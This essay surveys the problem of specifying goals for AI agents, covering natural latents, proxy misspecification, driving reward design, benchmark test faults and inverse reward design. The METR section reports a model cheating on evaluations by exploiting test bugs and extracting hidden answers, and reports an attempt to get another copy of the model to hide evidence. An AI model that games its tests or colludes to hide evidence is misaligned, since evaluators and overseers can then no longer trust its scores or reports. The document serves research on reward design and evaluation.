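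The reviewer adds that a solution can keep utility functions and gives the example of infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents with imprecise probabilities, but concedes that this theory has drawbacks. With either approach, a designer can assign value to large-scale things such as rooms and people without first reducing them to physics, but must still connect those things to whatever model the agent learns.

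### Values in somebody else's model

De Blanc's programmer has both models in written form, but when the goal comes from a person, the old model is in that person's head. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes the resulting difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which they infer and don't observe directly. For example, people see patterns of light and infer trees, cars and other people's moods. They also care about the things themselves, so someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to actually be happy, not just to believe it.

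This makes it hard to state what an AI should learn from a person. Someone may value the happiness of ghosts, and would not be satisfied by merely thinking the ghosts were happy. If there are no ghosts, no fact about the world corresponds to this wish. An AI that uses the person's model will predict the world badly wherever the person is mistaken. An AI that uses a better model may have no variable for the person's values to refer to.

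Wentworth considers two ways around the problem. The AI could ask people to rank pictures of possible worlds. But people would miss any atrocity that the pictures didn't show, and the AI might learn that they only want mass graves kept out of the news. Alternatively, the AI could describe its possible actions and ask people to rank those. People would then have to predict the consequences, and sometimes they would lack the concepts to do so, as someone from the Middle Ages would if asked about genetic engineering.

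People's behavior also doesn't fully reveal what they care about. A person may care about strangers whom their choices never affect, and none of those choices can show this. Wentworth makes this point about an ideal reasoner with a perfectly consistent utility function, so it doesn't depend on people being inconsistent.

Some latent variables, such as trees, are more promising than ghosts. Trees share a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so anyone who examines one learns something about the rest. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. In later work he tried to find out exactly when we can expect this.

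### Concepts that survive translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent uses its own latent variables to explain how the two parts are connected. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows Bob's latent variable can work out hers, whichever one Bob happens to use. The answer involves two conditions:

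- Mediation: once you know the latent variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: you can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* illustrates this with two drawings. Alice draws green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy with the purple ones erased. Bob adds purple lines of his own. Either finished picture shows all the green lines. Once you know those, seeing Alice's purple lines doesn't help you predict Bob's.

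Wentworth and Lorell prove that, if both agents' variables satisfy mediation, Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy. If it does, X₁ and X₂ each reveal her variable, so it can be worked out from Bob's, which accounts for every connection between X₁ and X₂. Conversely, if Alice has her guarantee, it must hold even when Bob uses X₁ itself as his variable. He can do so because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by hearing X₁ again. Alice's variable can therefore be worked out from X₁ and, by the same argument, from X₂.

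The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Both batches usually have the same majority unless the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Temperature is one of their main examples. Any small region of a gas in equilibrium gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Apart from sharing a temperature, distant regions are nearly independent, because collisions scramble their details. A quantum model that explains how the regions are connected must therefore determine the temperature, even if it doesn't include atoms. This makes the goal of de Blanc's thermostat unusually easy to keep fixed when its model changes.

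Good coffee is a less favourable case. Suppose that in Alice's model a cup is good or bad with equal chances, and each of two tasters independently judges it correctly four times in five. They agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time. In Bob's model the first taster says "good" or "bad" with equal chances, and the second gives the same verdict 68 per cent of the time. The two models make the same predictions about the verdicts, but Bob's contains no fact about whether the coffee was good. If we replace each taster with a panel of 101, each panel's majority will almost always be right. The quality of the coffee is then approximately a natural latent, and any model that fully explains why the panels agree must determine it almost exactly. However, such a model determines whatever the panels have in common, which might be a liking for sugar rather than an ability to recognise good coffee.

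The guarantee also requires the agents to agree on how to divide the world into parts and on what to predict about them. But an agent usually changes its ontology because the old predictions were wrong somewhere, and the theorem then applies only to the parts that the old model predicted correctly. Nor can the agents use the theorem to work out which word refers to which natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell mention some practical evidence that concepts tend to converge anyway: babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and engineers have successfully joined parts of separately trained neural networks.

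Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls natural latents a major foothold but says that his main focus is now finding the next one. The theory identifies which information matters at a distance, but gives less detail about how to represent it or about the laws that connect high-level variables. A commenter on the update doubts that concepts such as love and humour would be natural for a mind with a different architecture. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticises the worked examples for being mostly gases, dogs, coins and trees, and very rarely things like friendship or goodness. One reader proposed adding chairs, which vary enormously in shape and may have nothing in common except that a person can sit on them. The coffee designer's concept of "good" seems more like the concept of a chair than that of a gas.

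### Recovering a model from a capable agent

All these methods need access to the agent's model, but many trained agents have no separate part that can be identified as the model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover a model from the agent's choices alone.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states don't change. The agent accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. On every goal with up to n stages, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability P, its choices then determine an estimate whose error is at most

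√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent on goals with up to 101 stages, and a door opens on half of all pushes, the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1. Doubling the number of stages after the first, from 100 to 200, reduces this limit to about 0.07.

The method relies on either-or goals. To find out how often a push opens the door, an observer could let the agent choose between aiming for "at most k openings in 100 pushes" and "more than k". A competent agent will choose whichever is more likely. If it switches from one to the other when k is around 70, the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities, so nobody can extract them from its choices.

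In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, the environment had 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small and the agents could observe every state. The researchers say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it could observe only part of its environment.

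For someone trying to write a goal, the method's larger limitation is that the observer must supply the list of states. The method recovers only the probabilities of moving between them, which correspond to de Blanc's tables for actions. If each state is an arrangement of atoms, someone could use the finished table to predict everything that happens in a kitchen without learning which arrangements contain coffee. The observer also has to give the agent goals as sets of states, and anyone who could write "I have coffee" as such a set would already have solved the problem. Richens and colleagues add that they recover the environment's true dynamics, up to an error, and don't aim to recover the agent's subjective model. If they instead assumed that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same method would recover that model, but over the same list of states.

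### Looking for concepts in trained networks

Researchers who want the concepts themselves usually look inside the network. Each layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the network's input. To find a concept, researchers collect examples that contain it and others that don't, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart by their activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes the common assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, but acknowledges research on concepts that networks may encode in other ways. If a probe for "clean room" worked, a designer could use its score as the function of modelled states that Hibbard's cleaning robot needs.

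A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it as the designer imagines. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features responsible for probe scores in two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that they were largely different from the features that drive the text the models generate. A goal that relied on such a probe might therefore measure something that plays little part in the model's predictions. The study covers only these two models, both tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

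Separating one concept from another is also difficult. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested methods that break activations down into features, using concepts the researchers already knew. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing a single feature often affected many concepts, even in idealised settings. So even a designer who found a feature that responds only to diamonds might not be able to adjust the model's idea of diamonds without affecting its other concepts.

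Further training brings back the original problem, because the direction that meant "clean room" may mean something else after an update. Richens and colleagues note that probes may need retraining when the agent or its environment changes. The designer can keep the labelled examples and fit a new probe to each version of the network, much as Arbital proposes running the same search on each new model. This fixes the meaning of "clean" for rooms like those in the examples. But two probes that agree on every example can still disagree about a room where the dust has been sealed under varnish, and then someone has to decide whether that room is clean.

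## Finding what the function leaves out

A utility function can measure one thing correctly but omit something else its designer cares about. A cleaning robot that scores only the dirt in a room has no reason to spare letters lying on the floor. Sometimes the designer knowingly accepts the omission because the function is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Raising a proxy's score often improves what it stands for too, at least at first. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when raising the score further starts to do damage, and when that damage has no limit.

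### A proxy that counts one of two things

Suppose a person wants two things, in amounts a and b, and has a true utility of ln a + ln b. Doubling either amount adds about 0.69 to this utility, so an extra unit of either is worth less the more of it the person already has. Both things use the same limited resource, so a + b cannot exceed 100. The person starts with 20 of each and gives a robot a proxy that counts only a.

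| a (the proxy) | b | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

If the robot leaves b alone for as long as it can, utility rises until the spare resources run out. After that, every unit added to a comes out of b. At a = 80, a unit of b adds about four times as much utility as a unit of a, so the exchange already lowers utility. Once b falls below about 4.2, the person is worse off than at the start, and utility falls without limit as b nears 0, while the proxy keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Here a is an excellent guide to utility only up to 80, because beyond that point utility falls as a rises.

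Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this to a world with any number of attributes. The person's utility rises with each attribute, and a physical constraint forces trade-offs between them. The proxy also rises with each attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The robot can use any method that eventually drives the proxy as high as it will go. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and put the freed resources into an attribute the proxy includes.

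The lowest possible value may be tolerable. If something prevents b from falling below 10, the robot stops at a = 90 and the person is still better off than at the start. The main theorem therefore needs two conditions before the damage becomes unlimited:

- For any level of utility u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Roughly, anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.
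- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, the robot eventually lowers utility to u or below, whichever attributes the designer chose for the proxy. If the first condition fails, a robot can push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit without lowering utility that far.

The logarithm example meets the first condition. It would fail if the person's utility were a + b, because turning b into a would not lower their utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds whenever each attribute adds less and less utility per unit of resource as its amount grows.

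Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The highest possible utility is 20, with each score at 5. If no score can fall below 0, the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, which gives a utility of about 14.1. The community loses a good deal, but the loss is limited because the scores can't fall any further.

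The theorem applies only when something left out of the proxy competes for resources with something in it. A route planner can still safely leave out the result of a football match, however much the driver cares about it.

### Restricting the robot or revising the proxy

If the designer can't include everything, the robot could hold whatever the proxy omits at its starting value. In the example, b stays at 20, a stops at 80 and the person's utility ends at 7.38. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. But the robot has to recognise b to leave it alone, and the designer left b out of the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult when the omitted attributes are many and unknown.

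The person can also monitor the robot and, at regular intervals, either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot may behave arbitrarily badly between interventions. It could destroy a large amount of b for a tiny gain in a, so the only strategy that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to the extent that doing so helps the proxy. When such a robot reaches a = 80, the person can change the proxy to b. The robot then moves resources from a to b, and the person stops it at 50 each, where utility peaks at 7.82. If the person reacts too slowly, the robot gives up too much of a.

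Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes the attributes that are currently worth the most and the least per unit of resource, and the robot holds the rest constant. Suppose three equally important attributes, each with logarithmic utility, share 90 units of resource, split 60, 20 and 10. The robot first evens out the 60 and the 10 at 35 each. It then evens out one of the 35s and the 20 at 27.5 each. With further steps, all three approach 30.

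All this requires the person to know how much each attribute matters at the moment. That is reasonable to assume of someone who knows what they want but can't put it all into one function. It doesn't help someone who has never thought about b, unless they see b falling and realise that they mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that discuss limiting optimisation power. In the example, a robot too weak to get past a = 80 would do no harm, but only someone who knows about b could tell that the limit should be 80.

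### How many terms there are

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed the diamond maximiser, claims that human values have a great many such terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise assume that people care about too many attributes to list for a robot. The number matters because omitting a single term can be enough to cause unlimited damage. If a designer has a 95 per cent chance of remembering each term, independently of the others, the chance of a complete list is about 66 per cent for 8 terms and about 8 per cent for 50.

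Even a routine task like driving involves quite a few considerations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car, including those on pedestrians, cyclists, road maintenance and the climate. Passengers, manufacturers and regulators will weigh these differently, and so will people in different regions.

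Official measures are much narrower. California requires companies to report how many miles their cars drive per disengagement, which happens when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over. A safety driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble makes this figure worse, but may well prevent collisions.

A long list doesn't prove Yudkowsky's claim, since some of its items may be means to the same end. Fuel and wear, for instance, both matter largely because they cost money. But the designer still has to notice each of them, or the end they serve.

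### Comparing whole journeys

A designer can look for omissions that nobody has thought of by calculating the value the function gives a whole course of action and comparing it with judgements people find easy. Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for hand-written rewards, several of which work this way, and tried them on published research that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving.

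They reviewed 19 publications, including everything they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They chose ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to most of the researchers for missing details. The sample shows how academic and industrial researchers were writing rewards up to about 2021, but not what companies use in cars on public roads.

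The simplest check compares two journeys that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. A function that gives 1 point per kilometre and −10 for a crash wrongly ranks the crash higher on any trip longer than 20 kilometres. On a 30-kilometre trip, the crash scores 15 − 10 = 5 and staying parked scores 0. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the calculation, and in seven of those the crash scored higher.

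A function can rank the two journeys correctly and still favour absurd risks. Suppose the designer raises the penalty to −1,000. A successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 10, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 1,000 = −995, and staying parked is still worth 0. If the trip succeeds with probability p, driving and parking are equally good when

10 × p − 995 × (1 − p) = 0

This works out at 99.5 successful trips for every crash. Those trips and the 5 kilometres driven before the crash total 1,000 kilometres, so an agent that maximises this function will accept a crash every 1,000 kilometres. A designer who wants at most one crash in 500,000 kilometres has to set the penalty at −500,000. The calculation relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, with parking as the option ranked between a successful trip and a crash.

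By this measure, none of the nine functions required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for such drivers. Their estimate is rough, because they multiplied the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37 to account for alcohol, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of about 2,000 to close the gap. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

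Designers have a practical reason to use a mild crash penalty. An agent that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly conclude that it should never move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the designer has to write down the true value and can check it before training begins.

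### Hints, double counting and loopholes

Thirteen of the 19 publications rewarded the results of driving and also added hints, which reward ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. None of the eight closely studied papers that added hints discussed potential-based shaping or any other guarantee that the hints would leave the best policy unchanged. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a swerving driver. One team reported that its cars did not find the best line round the track, partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

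Outcomes that people want for their own sake can also conflict. A penalty for using fuel discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. With the right weights this does no harm, because the penalty for a collision far exceeds the penalty for the fuel. A reward for staying in the middle of the lane has no right weight, because nobody wants to be there for its own sake.

Other faults come from how the terms fit together. If a function has one penalty for collisions and another for repair bills, it counts a dented bumper twice. Collisions also hurt people and repair bills also reflect wear, so the designer has to separate out the overlap rather than delete either penalty. If a function rewards progress and omits comfort, it doesn't discourage the agent from accelerating and braking hard. Knox and colleagues suggest going through the possible attributes of the task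 to find missing terms, but this finds only those that somebody can name.

When a trained agent does something odd, the designer can score what it did, then score the same behaviour without the oddity. If the odd version scores higher, the function rewards the oddity. This test would have exposed the badly designed hints in the corridor, where stepping back and forth earned more than walking straight to the target. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a badly specified task, not to the learning algorithm, which is working as intended.

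*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but it objects that driving is too complex for checking by hand whether a function encourages unwanted behaviour to be practical. The objection is fair for the whole search for unwanted behaviour. A person can compare a function's rewards for crashing and staying parked in a few minutes, but only because people already know to check for crashes.

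### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers often write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function.

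They then watched 30 people from four American research universities design a reward. The group included 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and a postdoctoral researcher. All had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to train an agent to keep itself fed on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry.

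Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A correct choice was 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added hints. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the submitted functions had a best policy that also achieved the highest possible true score. When they were in opposite corners, only 47 per cent did, so the other 53 per cent failed to specify the task.

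One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The four numbers were:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks sensible alone, but under this function the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that stays there collects 0.3 on most steps, whereas one that leaves to find food may become thirsty on the way and lose 1 on every step until it gets back. Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of participants rated states one at a time like this, and only 30 per cent mentioned how the rewards would add up.

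Trial and error also led participants to fit their rewards to particular learning algorithms. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had tried another reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One passed over a function that scored about 138,000 over all of training and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm. The researchers didn't use the participants' own algorithms in this comparison, so a final choice may have worked well with the algorithm its designer used.

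A larger computer experiment supports this. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). A designer who watched one agent learn could therefore tell very little about how the function would work with another.

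The study covers only one toy task, and many of its experts were still students. More experienced designers might do better in an hour. But real tasks are usually harder and rarely come with a true score for checking the result.

Knox and colleagues accept some changes that a designer makes after watching an agent. If jerky driving makes the designer realise that comfort matters, adding a term for comfort brings the function closer to what the designer wants. But a designer who adjusts a number only because the agent then learns faster may be changing the goal without knowing it.

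### What stronger agents did to flawed rewards

A designer who tests a function on a weak agent may see nothing wrong with it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic and diabetes treatment, and in an Atari game. They defined a true reward for each task and nine flawed versions in all. They then trained agents on the flawed rewards and made them more capable, mainly by giving them neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

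In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the flawed reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks moved their car from the slip road into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose that merging slows ten cars to 80 kilometres an hour, while stopping one lets the other nine travel at 90. Stopping the car then raises the average speed from 80 to 81, which increases the flawed reward even though the passengers in that car never finish their commute.

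The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even for fully trained agents, but this is limited reassurance. In the logarithm example, the proxy and the true utility rise together from a = 20 to a = 80, and someone who saw only that range would have no warning of what happens beyond it. The same thing can happen when an agent optimises a learned model of people's judgements too hard.

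Some of the flaws did no damage. In the Atari game, a reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible led larger networks to fly more skilfully, which also raised the ordinary score. A few agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

In the diabetes task, whether larger networks did worse depends on whose goal the true reward represents. The flawed reward measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward measured the expected cost of treatment for a patient who can't afford the safest option. Larger networks reduced the risk but prescribed more insulin, and the total cost rose. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, about 4,200 extra units cancel out the saving from one avoided visit. A patient with generous insurance might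 well consider health risk the true reward.

The researchers chose the flaws themselves, so five in nine isn't an estimate of how often real mistakes cause harm, and their agents were tiny by today's standards. But the experiment shows that a flaw can go undetected in tests on a weaker agent. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

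### Software tests as goals

Programmers have long written goals as automated tests. Here x is a change to a program, g runs the tests on it, and h is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. AI companies score coding models this way, and test writers face the same problem as people who write driving rewards.

One widely used set, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and must write a fix without seeing the tests. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the problems, which found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

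In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different one fails. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

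The way OpenAI selected its sample helps to explain why these functions contain unwanted terms. It took the problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and overly strict tests would be common among those. A lenient test, which accepts bad solutions, would tend to make a problem look solved and keep it out of the sample. The audit therefore can't show how common lenient tests are, or what share of all 500 problems is faulty. If the other 362 had no faults, the share would be about 16 per cent.

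OpenAI also found that the score didn't reflect where an answer came from, and that part of the apparent skill was familiarity with the software projects' history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of these, its reasoning included details from the software's later release notes, which helped it guess a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't.

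OpenAI at first recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes its later audit of the 731 public tasks in that set. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. Of these, researchers working with AI agents judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the whole set), while software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the set was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Only the flagged tasks got the closer review, so the other 445 could contain more faults. OpenAI also sells coding models that others compare using these scores, so an independent audit would be useful.

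This time the reviewers did find tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, and the researchers and their agents chose it in 4.1 per cent. The pass rates suggest that broken tasks inflated some scores. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them.

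### When the agent attacks the test

A capable agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

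The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR chose the tasks and decided which runs involved cheating, and any that it missed would make the lowest figure too high. The results also don't give a general rate of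 cheating, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. METR did the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

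Test designers can add a rule against each trick they discover, as Knox and colleagues suggest for loopholes in driving rewards, but this depends on discovering the tricks. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught other incidents, including an attempt to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR would be more worried by a future model that appeared to misbehave much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. If a function subtracts points only for detected cheating, an agent can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by hiding it better.

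## Learning the goal from people instead of writing it

A designer can avoid writing the reward function by collecting evidence of what people want, such as examples of good behaviour or choices between two results, and having a program infer a function that explains it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng suggest this for tasks like driving, where it may be hard to state exactly how to trade off competing aims. They assume that an expert driver maximises a weighted sum of features that someone has already chosen, so the program only has to find the weights.

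### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding the best behaviour for a given reward. It starts with behaviour, assumes it is the best available, and looks for a reward that explains it. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and described the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy, because there is always more than one. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour.

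More observation can remove some of this ambiguity. A driver who always takes the motorway may like speed or dislike traffic lights. An observer can tell which by watching the same driver in a town where the fastest road has lights.

This stops working if the observer doesn't know how rational the driver is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, biases included. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. Three of the pairs that fit are:

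- They like coffee and choose the best option.
- They hate coffee and always choose the worst option.
- They want nothing in particular, and their planner produces coffee-drinking whatever the reward is.

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing behaviour cannot show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

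When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and argue that this preference doesn't help. Changing "likes coffee and chooses well" into "hates coffee and chooses badly" only takes two extra minus signs. An even simpler explanation assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, which treats every mistake as intended. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases takes a longer program. The argument is partly informal because program lengths depend on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the realistic account is the shortest.

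The observer therefore needs an assumption it can't get from behaviour alone, for example that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

Programs that infer goals from people's choices usually model people as noisily rational, which means they choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Someone who values coffee one unit more than tea then chooses coffee over tea about 73 per cent of the time. This model allows for random mistakes but not consistent ones. If someone means to save money but overspends every payday, the program assigns a higher probability each month to their not wanting to save.

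### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers can usually describe the goal, even if they get part of it wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer wrote the reward with a particular setting in mind, so it is good evidence only of what they want in that setting.

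In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, and prefers it to stay on the dirt. The robot then meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention because she never thought of it.

Each candidate for the true reward is a list of weights, w, one for each feature of a route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the training setting:

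P(written reward given w) ∝ exp(β × true value, according to w, of the behaviour it leads to in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the robot can reverse this to find how likely each w is:

P(w given written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

Here φ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows the written reward, and w·φ is the sum of those amounts, weighted by w. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so dividing by it measures how good her choice was compared with the alternatives.

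Suppose the training map has a route across 8 squares of dirt and a shorter one across 4 squares of grass. Dirt costs 1 point per square. Alice could write a cost of 1 or 3 for grass, and the robot begins by considering both equally likely to be what she wants. She writes 3, which sends the robot along the dirt at a cost of 8 instead of 12. With β = 1, someone who truly minds grass that much would write 3 with probability

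e⁻⁸ ÷ (e⁻⁸ + e⁻¹²) ≈ 0.98

If grass really cost only 1, the grass route would cost 4, and Alice would write 3 with probability e⁻⁸ ÷ (e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.02. The robot can therefore be 98 per cent sure that she minds the grass.

The robot learns nothing about lava from Alice's reward, because the training map has no lava. Lava's weight in w is multiplied by zero in φ and in every term of Z(w). If the robot initially assigned equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or +10 points per square, it still does after reading the reward.

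Suppose the robot is now on a map where the straight route to the target crosses 6 squares of dirt and 2 of lava, while a detour crosses 12 squares of dirt. The target is worth 20 points.

| Points per square of lava | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as Alice wrote it) | 14 | 8 |
| −10 | −6 | 8 |
| +10 | 34 | 8 |

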